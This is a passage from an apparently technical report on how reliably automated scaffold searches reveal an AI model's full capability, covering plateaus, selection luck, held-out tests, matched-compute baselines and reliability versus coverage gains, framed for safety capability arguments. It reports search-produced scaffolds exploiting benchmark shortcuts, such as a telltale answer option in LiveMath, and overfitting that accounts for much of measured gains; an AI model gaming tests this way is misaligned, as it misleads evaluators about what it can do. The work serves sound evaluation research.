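$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

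If p is 0.0001, this comes to about 30,000 proposals. Published searches are far shorter. *Scale and Selection* (2026), which improves scaffolds for robot control, uses 30 rounds with one new scaffold in each. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs AFlow five times for 20 rounds in each setting. One of the longest searches, in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (Seyoum and Mittur, 2026), generated 990 scaffolds and evaluated 958 of them.

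If each proposal has a probability p of improving on the current best design, the chance that 20 proposals all fail is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 0.05 when p is 13.9%. Twenty failures therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of improvement per proposal is below about 14%.

| Search | Proposals | Chance of finding a design with p = 0.0001 | Highest p consistent with failure every time |
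|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 20 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Meta Agent Search | 30 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Meta-Harness, typical run | 60 | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Seyoum and Mittur | 958 | 9.1% | 0.3% |

The last column makes these searches look better than they are, because only the failures since the last improvement count. After the 14 failed rounds in AFlow's MATH log, each further round could still have had up to a 19% chance of improvement.

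The workflow search in *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026) found its best designs at iterations 11 to 29 on six benchmarks, and the paper concludes that premature convergence is not a concern. These late discoveries show that the searches had not stalled early, but they are not evidence that the searches had run out of improvements by the end. A limit of 20 iterations would have missed some of the best designs.

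All these figures assume that proposals are independent, but in most searches they aren't, because the proposer reads an archive of earlier designs. The archive can raise p by supplying parts for the next design, or lower it by drawing every proposal towards the same idea. Suppose half of all runs commit early to an approach from which the proposer never finds the best design, while the other half have a 10% chance of finding it in each round. The average chance per round is 5%, so the formula gives a 36% chance that a 20-round run will miss the best design. The actual chance is 56%, because more proposals don't help the half that are stuck.

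### When earlier designs make the search worse

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether an archive helps. They used a loop like that of Meta Agent Search and varied only the designs given to the proposer. One version gave it every earlier design, as in the original. Another gave it only the seven hand-designed agents that seeded the archive, and none of its own previous attempts. A third gave it the seven designs with the best scores so far. They ran each version three times on four benchmarks, chose the agent with the best training score and measured it on separate test questions. The figures are average test scores.

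| Benchmark | Best seed agent | All earlier designs shown | Only seed agents shown | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the proposer all of its earlier attempts worked less well than showing it none of them. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, where the gap was more than ten points. The search that showed all attempts also produced many poor agents on that benchmark. Its best fifteen averaged 22.4% on the training questions, compared with 39.8% for the search that showed none.

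El and colleagues recommend showing the model the best earlier designs. This version had slightly higher training scores than the one that ignored earlier attempts, but its test average was 0.7 points lower. Three runs are too few to tell the two apart, since the listed spreads on DROP and MGSM range from 2 to almost 8 points. Both have a clearer advantage over the version that used the full archive. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' mathematics search, which did better when it began with an empty archive.

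The version with no memory of its own attempts reached 51.8% on MGSM, while the original version reached 41.2% in the same space of programs. An evaluator who had run only the original might have taken 41.2% as roughly the solver's limit. The independence assumption is also most accurate for the version without memory, because each proposal is based on the same material.

El and colleagues also measured how similar the discovered agents were. They recorded which training questions each agent answered correctly and compared these records using cosine similarity, which here is the number of questions both agents solved divided by the square root of the product of their totals. They found little diversity overall, and the least when the proposer saw only the best designs. Similarity was lowest when the proposer saw the full archive, but partly because those agents were weaker, and weaker agents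 tend to score as less similar. Two agents that each solve a random 60 of 100 questions share about 36, for a similarity of 0.6, while two that each solve a random 20 share about 4, for a similarity of 0.2. El and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but a second measure showed similar trends.

Coverage, the share of questions that at least one discovered agent answers correctly, avoids this problem. It was highest when the proposer ignored its earlier attempts. Building on the best designs found so far concentrates the search on one kind of solution, which helps if that kind includes the best possible design but otherwise hurts.

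The study also worked out when a search pays for itself. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c the designed agent's cost per question and a its accuracy, and let c_s and a_s be the same quantities for the best seed agent. The designed agent costs less per correct answer once the number of questions n satisfies

$$\frac{C_0+nc}{na}<\frac{c_s}{a_s}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{C_0}{a\,c_s/a_s-c}.$$

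If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. On DROP and MMLU, the version without memory broke even at about 15,000 questions. In all other cases, the designed agent cost more per correct answer at any scale. Ordinary developers therefore have little reason to pay for a longer search, but someone who wants to know the most a model can do may have to.

### Better designs that the search does not keep

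A plateau can continue even after the proposer has written a better design. In Seyoum and Mittur's largest search, the solver had to find the causes of failures in hardware designs. By iteration 8, the search had selected a scaffold that solved 3 of 12 tasks, and it kept that scaffold through iteration 99. The archive also contained a scaffold that had solved 4 tasks, and the archive's scaffolds together had solved 10.

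The rule for replacing the selected scaffold explains much of this. A new scaffold had to solve every task the old one had solved, plus at least one more, with a single attempt at each. If the old scaffold solves each of its three tasks 70% of the time, even an exact copy would solve all three in only 34% of trials. A better scaffold would therefore usually fail the test. The four-task scaffold may not have been better, though, because its score was the highest of 958 from single attempts and was probably lucky.

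*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured this kind of luck by evaluating one unchanged scaffold ten times on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. With that much noise, a scaffold that is truly three points better than another would score lower in 30% of single comparisons. Luck can also create a plateau. If a search had happened to record the 55.4, a new scaffold with a true average of 53, four and a half points above the old scaffold's mean, would fall short of that record 72% of the time.

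Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that searches over agent designs stall mainly because selection fails to identify the improvements that proposers write. To test whether proposers do write improvements, they had one write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then ran each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts, and the average skill in 49.2%. That lead is weak evidence by itself, because even if all 100 skills were equally good, their averages over 160 attempts could have a standard deviation of up to four points, and the luckiest skill could easily land eight points above the mean.

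They controlled for luck better in their other comparison. They picked the best skill for each task and compared the result with what the same procedure would give if all the skills were equally good. The real skills scored 3.4 points higher, so better skills did exist, but the differences were small.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the usual selection rules could find the better skills in a second pool of 100. They gave each rule one or two attempts per skill and used the remaining attempts to measure the skill's true quality. Choosing by score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Model judges that read the full record of an attempt did no better. When score-based selection replaced the original scaffold, 62% of the replacements were worse, though that figure is very uncertain. The results cover only text skills on one benchmark, and a method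 that edits control code may produce larger and more visible differences.

If a proposal is better with probability p and the search detects the improvement with probability q, the log shows an improvement with probability pq, so the calculation of failures limits pq rather than p. If q is one half, 20 failures are consistent with a p of up to 28%.

Even a perfectly measured score may be a poor guide to where to search next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, compared how much further search improved each agent in four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not have the largest average improvement in any pool. A search that always builds on its current best agent can miss designs it could have reached from another starting point.

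### Repeating the search

One check is to run the search again and see whether it gives the same result. Zeng and colleagues did this with 1,030 independent runs of seven methods across six models and four benchmarks. They separated the variance in one finished scaffold's score when it is evaluated repeatedly (σ²) from the variance in true quality between scaffolds from separate runs (τ²). The score from a single run evaluated once has a total variance of σ² + τ².

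The standard deviation τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark. Some searches therefore ended at almost the same level every time, while others depended heavily on the run. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

runs. Across 171 results in nine papers, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, where the total standard deviation is about 4.1, detecting such a lead takes 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1², or 23 runs per method. Only 6 of the 171 results averaged more than one run. With one run each, an evaluator would pick the best of four text-editing methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, when guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

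Other groups report much steadier results. *RRSI* (2026) ran each search twice, and the two runs differed by at most 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and at most 0.6 on eight other sets of tasks. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) ran three searches per condition, and the standard deviations were below one point. Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but close agreement on nine sets of tasks is unlikely to be luck. Repeatability evidently depends on the method and the tasks. The order of the tasks can matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studied agents that store lessons in memory as they work, and found that shuffling the tasks turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5%.

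Separate runs of a search can reach similar scores with different designs. In *Code-to-Harness* (2026), which builds scaffolds for numerical optimisation, a second run produced a different algorithm with similar performance. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) used ten random seeds, and the final workflows differed in which agents they included and in what order. This could mean that many designs come close to the best possible score. It could equally mean that each run got stuck at a different local optimum with a similar score.

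Restarts work best when a discovery depends on an early choice. In the example where half of all runs are stuck, extending one run from 20 to 40 rounds lowers the chance of missing the best design only from 56% to 51%. Two separate 20-round runs lower it to 31% with the same number of proposals. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a real case in which agents tried to improve scientific machine-learning models. Routine engineering produced similar gains in every run, but the large gain on one benchmark depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs.

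Agreement between restarts is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compared three search methods on 112 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, and ran each search twice. The unoptimised scaffold scored 51.5%.

| Search method | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 47.9 | 50.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| AutoSaddler | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Repeated runs of one search method can agree without having found the best design, because they share the same proposer, instructions and search space and can all miss the same designs. The two Meta-Harness runs scored almost the same as each other and as the starting scaffold. From those runs alone, one could reasonably conclude that the scaffold had no room for improvement, yet AutoSaddler found scaffolds seven to nine points better. AutoSaddler's developers ran the competing methods themselves and may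 not have got the best results from them, but the higher scores still show that better designs existed.

### Changing the proposer or planting a good design

Changing the search procedure can expose limits that restarts of the same procedure share. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own search procedure while it looks for better programs. In seven of its runs, no candidate beat the starting program until the agent had made such a revision. However, the first revision came after a median of four attempts and never later than the eighth, so more attempts with the original procedure might also have worked. In another run, no candidate beat the record set at attempt 24, and the main cost terms had converged to similar values across independently designed programs. This convergence is better evidence of a real limit than the plateau alone, because it gives a reason why the score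 stopped improving.

A simpler check is to keep the search procedure and change the proposer. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, changing the proposer raised the same solver's score a great deal. The human-written scaffold still beat every automated one, so a team that tried only AI proposers would have stopped too early.

Proposers may also agree because the search space is narrow. This probably contributed to the agreement among the seven proposers that Lin and colleagues tested, none of which could edit the control code.

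An evaluator can test the search by taking a scaffold that repeated measurements have shown to be good and planting it among the candidates under an ordinary name. If the search fails to select it, the selection rule is at fault. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with the second pool was close to this, since they knew each skill's measured quality but the selection rules did not use it.

To test the proposer as well, the evaluator can withhold the good scaffold and start the search from a much weaker one. If the search ends well below the withheld scaffold's score, it has missed a better design in its search space. If all ten of ten runs match that score, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the search does so at least 74% of the time. That rate applies only to designs like the withheld one, which people or earlier searches had already found and which may be described in the proposer's training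 data. An unfamiliar design could be far harder to find.

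## Whether a gain comes from the design or from extra attempts and reused tests

A search can miss better scaffolds and overstate how good its selected scaffold is. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky scaffolds. A search also makes many attempts at the same tasks, which raises scores even if the scaffold never changes.

### Picking the luckiest of 25 designs

Suppose a search writes 25 designs that all have a true accuracy of 50%. It scores each one once on 20 questions, and their errors are independent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

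$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} = 0.112,$$

or about 11 points. Most scores will fall between 39% and 61%, but the search selects the highest. The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.97 × 11.2, or 22 points, so the winner appears to be about 72% accurate. The search has gained nothing, because any of the other 24 designs would do equally well.

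The table shows how many points too high the winner's score is on average when all designs are truly 50% accurate.

| Designs compared | 20 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 28 | 13 | 6 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the bias, while adding designs increases it slowly. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce this kind of bias, so the bias is largest when the designs are equally good.

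Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for designs that do differ. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and each design's score has an independent error of e, the best of K designs looks too good by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.97 for 25 designs). Suppose the true accuracies vary by 5 points. With 20 questions, the winner appears to be 24 points better than the average design, but only 4 of those points are real. With 500 questions, it appears to be 11 points better, and 9 are real. A larger test therefore gives a more honest score and also helps the search pick a better design.

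### What repeats and held-out tasks correct

A design can score above its true accuracy because its attempts happened to go well or because the questions happened to suit it. Repeating the same questions averages out only the first kind of luck. If every design has a 50% chance on every question, the winner's score is too high by 22 points on average with one attempt per question, and by 11 with four. But if each design always solves a particular half of all possible questions and always fails the rest, repeats give the same scores every time, and the winner's score is still 22 points too high on average.

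In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each, without changing them, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be due to chance alone.

One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. Chance differences between runs therefore account for about half of the variance (the standard deviation squared) to expect in its score on a new sample of 500 tasks. The other half comes from which tasks are in the sample, and repeating the runs on the same tasks can't reduce it.

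Testing on held-out tasks corrects for both kinds of luck. If the evaluator scores only the winner on new questions, the winner's expected score is 50%, no matter how many designs the search tried. The new score has a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions, but it is not biased upward. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds on this by repeatedly splitting a benchmark to estimate how well a whole procedure of tuning and then deploying works.

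The bias returns if the evaluator scores all 25 designs on the held-out questions and reports the best score, as happened in the ARC experiment with Meta Agent Search. If its roughly 25 agents all had a true success rate of 8.0%, the same as the best hand-designed agent's score, the highest score among them would have been about 11% by chance, with 300 attempts each. The reported score was 13.7%, so luck could explain about half of the lead but probably not all of it.

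Testing on held-out tasks also fails to reveal a shortcut that still works on those tasks. In LiveMath, the multiple-choice benchmark with a telltale answer option, Ding and colleagues found that option in 53 of the 124 test questions. The scaffold that a search produced for Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly but only 31% of the others.

### Designs that share the same questions

Most searches score every design on the same questions, so the errors in the scores aren't independent. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Only errors that differ between designs can change which one wins.

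If half of the error variance in the example with 25 designs is shared, each design's own error has a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and the winner's score is too high by about 16 points instead of 22. The shared error moves all 25 scores up or down together by about another 8 points, and testing more designs does not average it out. In the extreme case where every design solves exactly the same questions, all 25 tie and there is no selection bias, but their common score can still easily be 11 points off.

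A search usually measures a candidate's gain over the current version. An even split between error specific to one candidate and error shared by all of them is realistic, since in Hu and Tang's experiments 44% to 60% of the error variance in that gain was specific to the candidate. The shared error arose partly because all candidates were compared with the same current version. If that version scored low by chance, every candidate looks better by comparison. An evaluator therefore needs to retest the starting scaffold, along with the winner, on the held-out tasks.

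Testing two designs on the same questions makes them easier to compare, because only the questions on which their results differ matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks. The best scaffold scored 67% and the worst 40%, but their results differed on only eight tasks, of which the better scaffold solved six. Two equally good scaffolds would split eight such tasks at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

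### How much real searches overstate their gains

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current version. The search compared versions on the same questions in every round, and Hu and Tang measured the true accuracy on 600 other questions.

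The final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. In the Banking77 searches with 16 questions, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC, a benchmark for classifying questions. The held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for another. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't help. One rule chose a winner on half of the selection questions and kept it only if it also did better on the other half. Searches with this rule ended 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

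Hu and Tang got better results with a small audit, in which they scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used. The audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement. It took only 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used.

These experiments changed only instructions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a similar problem in searches over whole scaffolds. They compared Meta Agent Search, another program-search system called ShinkaEvolve, and a baseline that asks a model for 50 scaffolds independently and keeps the best. The searches selected scaffolds on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and the final test used the 2025 problems. The solver, GPT-4.1-nano, attempted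 each problem three times during both selection and the final test.

Every search method's accuracy dropped by more than 10% from the 2024 problems to the 2025 problems, compared with about 5% for majority voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 problems may be harder, but that would affect voting too. All the selected scaffolds did worse than majority voting on the 2025 problems. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the scaffolds ten more times, the scaffolds also scored lower on the 2024 problems than first reported, which is direct evidence that luck had inflated the original scores.

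Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be expensive. The recommended alternative is to test them all briefly and then retest the top fifth with more attempts, at an estimated half the cost. With this two-stage test and a more robust way of comparing scores, the baseline of independent proposals found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Separating the design from the extra computation

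Even a correctly measured gain may come from extra computation. A matched-budget comparison tests for this by giving the original scaffold as much computation as the new one, for instance through repeated attempts or more model calls. If the original then scores just as well, the gain came from the extra computation rather than the new design.

Ding and colleagues combine this comparison with their test for shortcuts. Let S(H₀) be the original scaffold's score, S(H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ) its score with the same computation as the new scaffold, and S(Ĥ) the new scaffold's score. S(Ĥⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ) is the new scaffold's score after the removal of every detected shortcut. The gain then splits into

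$$\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The analysis covered three search methods and 11 solvers. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining third or so could be due to better design. These averages depend heavily on the benchmarks, since two of the four, ALFWorld and LiveMath, had shortcuts that were easy to find.

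Extra computation mattered most on CREATE, a benchmark that rewards long lists of varied, high-quality answers. The new scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per question, and the original scaffold achieved about half of its gain when given the same budget. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original scaffold did better than the new one with the same amount of computation.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, 94% of the gain for Qwen3-30B remained after both checks. Much of it came from a guardrail that detects when the scaffold has failed to parse a command, which is useful on any coding task. But the gain that remains is only an upper limit on the real improvement. For two other solvers, the whole gain remained, yet their new scaffolds did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

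### Scaffold search against plain repeated attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between searching for a scaffold and trying again. It tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with 28 corrected tasks. Every method starts from a scaffold with only a shell and gets five attempts per task.

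- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts in the original scaffold and picks one.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the original scaffold, but each new attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
- *Shared scaffold search* tries all the tasks once, revises the scaffold based on the records, and repeats this. It uses Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that looks up existing scaffolds elsewhere.
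- *Per-task scaffold revision* rewrites the scaffold separately for each task after each attempt.

The first of the five rounds uses the original scaffold, so both revision methods have only four chances to change it.

In one experiment, the agents had no access to the tests that determine whether a task is solved. Parallel sampling used the attempt that the model rated best of its five, and the other methods used their last attempt or last scaffold. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

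| Method, without tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Shared scaffold search | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Per-task scaffold revision | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

The shared search ended an average of 0.8 points below where it started, mostly because of a drop of almost six points with GPT-5.4. The average drop is too small to mean anything, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.9% instead of 59.4% when Wang and colleagues measured the original scaffold again for their next experiment. The gain from parallel sampling is more convincing because all three models improved. Per-task revision came within half a point of parallel sampling on average, so the poor result applies mainly to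 the search for one scaffold that suits every task.

In the other experiment, the methods received a pass-or-fail test result after each attempt. Every row of the table except the top one shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

| Method, with tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 67.6 |
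| Parallel sampling | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 | 87.1 |
| Shared scaffold search | 83.2 | 89.3 | 64.6 | 79.0 |
| Per-task scaffold revision | 89.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 85.6 |

The shared search raised the average by 11 points, but five parallel attempts in the unchanged scaffold raised it by 14. That gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. With the two stronger models, the shared search did about as well as the parallel attempts, so revising the scaffold neither helped nor hurt much. In single attempts, the shared search scored 69.7%, only two points above the original scaffold.

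Wang and colleagues then tested whether the search had produced a scaffold that works on new tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose among the resulting scaffolds, and the remaining 34 to measure the final result. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. The average was 63.2% before and after.

The edits help explain why. With per-task revision, most edits recorded fixes for particular tasks, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in a given dataset. These fixes saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but rarely helped with the hardest ones. The shared search produced more general rules, such as creating required files early, and added code to enforce them. These edits were sensible too, but they left the same hard tasks unsolved.

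### How fair the comparison is

The results with tests favour methods that retry. Parallel sampling can make five attempts and submit whichever one passes, but someone with a new problem often has no tests to check the attempts against. The paper lists 82.0% as parallel sampling's score for both one attempt and five, because the tests determined which attempt was submitted. Comparing that figure with the 69.7% from the shared search would be misleading.

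Once the developer has run the search, a good scaffold needs only one attempt per task, whereas parallel sampling needs five every time. This budget does not account for that difference. The difference would be a strong argument for scaffold search if the scaffold had improved results on new tasks, but there was no improvement on the held-out tasks. Parallel sampling also did better in the experiment without tests, where it had no special access to the right answer.

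The short search is a more serious limitation, because published searches often try dozens of scaffolds. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget from five rounds to ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Without tests, the shared search scored 71.9%, against 73.6% for parallel sampling. With tests, it solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once, against 88.7% for parallel sampling, and on held-out tasks it scored 63.0%, below the original scaffold's 63.3%. Per-task revision reached 94.4% with tests, about one task more than sequential refinement.

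Ten rounds are still few, and longer searches sometimes help. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), scaffolds written by Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept improving as the search grew from 10 to 20 rounds. Wang and colleagues' budget was generous in another way, because it excluded the cost of revising the scaffold.

They attribute the poor results to Terminal-Bench leaving little room for a better scaffold. A shell is enough for most tasks that the models can solve, and the remaining failures may reflect the models' limits. This is convincing for scores over five attempts, since GPT-5.4 with sequential refinement left only about six tasks unsolved. It is less convincing for single attempts, because GPT-5.4 solved 76% of the tasks in one attempt but 87% in at least one of five. A scaffold could have gained up to 11 points by making those successes reliable.

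The held-out experiment also chose among the scaffolds using scores on only 10 tasks. Such a score has a standard error of about 15 points, so the choice was mostly luck, and the search may have produced a better scaffold that was not selected. With two runs of each of the 34 final tasks, one success changes a model's score by 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

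That study also tested only one search method. Zhang and colleagues responded with HarnessCompass, a method that bans task-specific edits. The scaffold it produced carried over to held-out SWE-bench tasks much better than the older method's did. Scaffold search can therefore produce improvements that carry over to new tasks, at least on that benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test how well the original scaffold would do with the same total computation.

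### Long games, where revising the scaffold helped

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on ARC-AGI-3. In each of its 25 public games, the agent sees a coloured grid but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the actions a human needs to the actions the agent used, capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human therefore scores 0.25.

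The experiment compared sequential refinement in a fixed scaffold with per-task revision, under a limit of 2,000 game actions. Both started from VISTA, a strong scaffold for visual games, with its memory switched off. One version of per-task revision could edit only the memory, while the other could also write skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events). The figures are average scores out of 100.

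| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

These gains are too large for chance to explain. With Claude Opus 4.8, full revision beat the fixed scaffold in 19 of the 25 games and did worse in four.

One game shows how the revisions helped. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols but misread their size. When it could edit only its memory, it wrote long notes about combinations that had failed and was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. With full revision, it wrote a short program that read the symbols' pixels and checked whether one was a rotation or reflection of another. It then solved that level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

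The budget here covers only game actions, not thinking or running programs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, and some of those tools searched many possible moves without using any actions. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation. The study also doesn't include a fixed version of VISTA that lets the agent write and run programs from the start, which would show how much that ability alone adds.

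EdgeBench provides a stricter comparison because both methods got 12 hours, including any time spent revising the scaffold. In its five game tasks, the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a theme park, and can submit new versions for scoring along the way. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex. Revising the scaffold for each task raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, although the GPT-5.4 scores improved on only three of the five tasks.

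The benefit of the revisions also took time to appear with GPT-5.4. After two hours, the model averaged 33 with per-task revision and 41 with the fixed scaffold, so a comparison with a two-hour limit would have favoured the fixed scaffold. The two were level after four hours, and revision led at the end.

Wang and colleagues attribute the different results to differences between the tasks. The games leave much more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench. The games' rules are unfamiliar, so the agent learns things the model didn't already know, and frequent feedback quickly shows whether a change has worked. Length probably matters too, because an agent can use a tool hundreds of times within one long game. On Terminal-Bench, the agent already had a shell where it could write any program it needed.

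The experiments also differed in models, starting scaffolds and types of budget, so they can't separate the effects of these features. The game experiments didn't include a search for one shared scaffold, the method that did worst on Terminal-Bench. The agent revised its scaffold for a single game and was scored on the same game, and nobody tested whether the revised scaffold would help in another.

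## More reliable success versus new tasks solved

A better scaffold can raise a model's single-attempt score by making it succeed regularly on tasks it used to solve only occasionally, even if it solves no new ones. A better scaffold could also leave that score almost unchanged while enabling the model to solve a few tasks it used to fail every time. An average score doesn't distinguish these cases, but they have different consequences for safety.

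### Reliability gains and coverage gains

A model makes a reliability gain when it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved sometimes, and a coverage gain when it solves tasks it never solved before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction formally for models before and after training, and the definitions also apply to scaffolds. Let p be the model's chance of solving a task in the original scaffold and q its chance in the new one. The change is a reliability gain if q > p > 0 and a coverage gain if p = 0 and q > 0.

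Suppose a model in its original scaffold has a 10% success rate on each of 50 tasks and never solves another 50. Scaffold A raises the 10% to 60%. Scaffold B leaves it at 10% but lets the model solve 25 of the other tasks 10% of the time.

| Scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 50% |
| A (reliability gain) | 30% | 50% |
| B (coverage gain) | 7.5% | 75% |

A search that selects by average score would choose A, even though B solves half as many tasks again.

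An inability argument has to cover both kinds of gain because attackers differ. An attacker who can retry freely and recognise a success needs to succeed only once. With a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87%. A reliability gain mostly saves this attacker time, but a coverage gain may make a previously impossible plan possible. If the first failure alerts the victim, however, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 2% chance of success, so reliability is decisive. Reliability also matters for plans with many steps. A ten-step plan succeeds 0.1% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of success, and 60% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

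No number of failed attempts proves that p, the true success rate on a task, is zero. After 128 attempts that all fail, p could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. After 64 failures it could be 4.6%, and after three it could be 63%. Studies with few attempts per task will therefore mistake many reliability gains for coverage gains.

Coverage can also change by chance. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool, then compared it with the untrained version on 100 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. The training had included no mathematics, and neither version had a tool for these problems. Each version still solved three problems that the other never did.

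### Small models in optimised scaffolds

Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of gain in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, where elicitation means a reliability gain and expansion means a coverage gain. They used Meta-Harness, the search system by Lee and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. Each search ran for 20 rounds and produced up to 40 scaffolds for a fairly small open model. They then ran the selected scaffold 64 or 128 times on every test task. As a stronger reference, they ran the original scaffold with either a larger model from the same family or the same model at higher reasoning effort.

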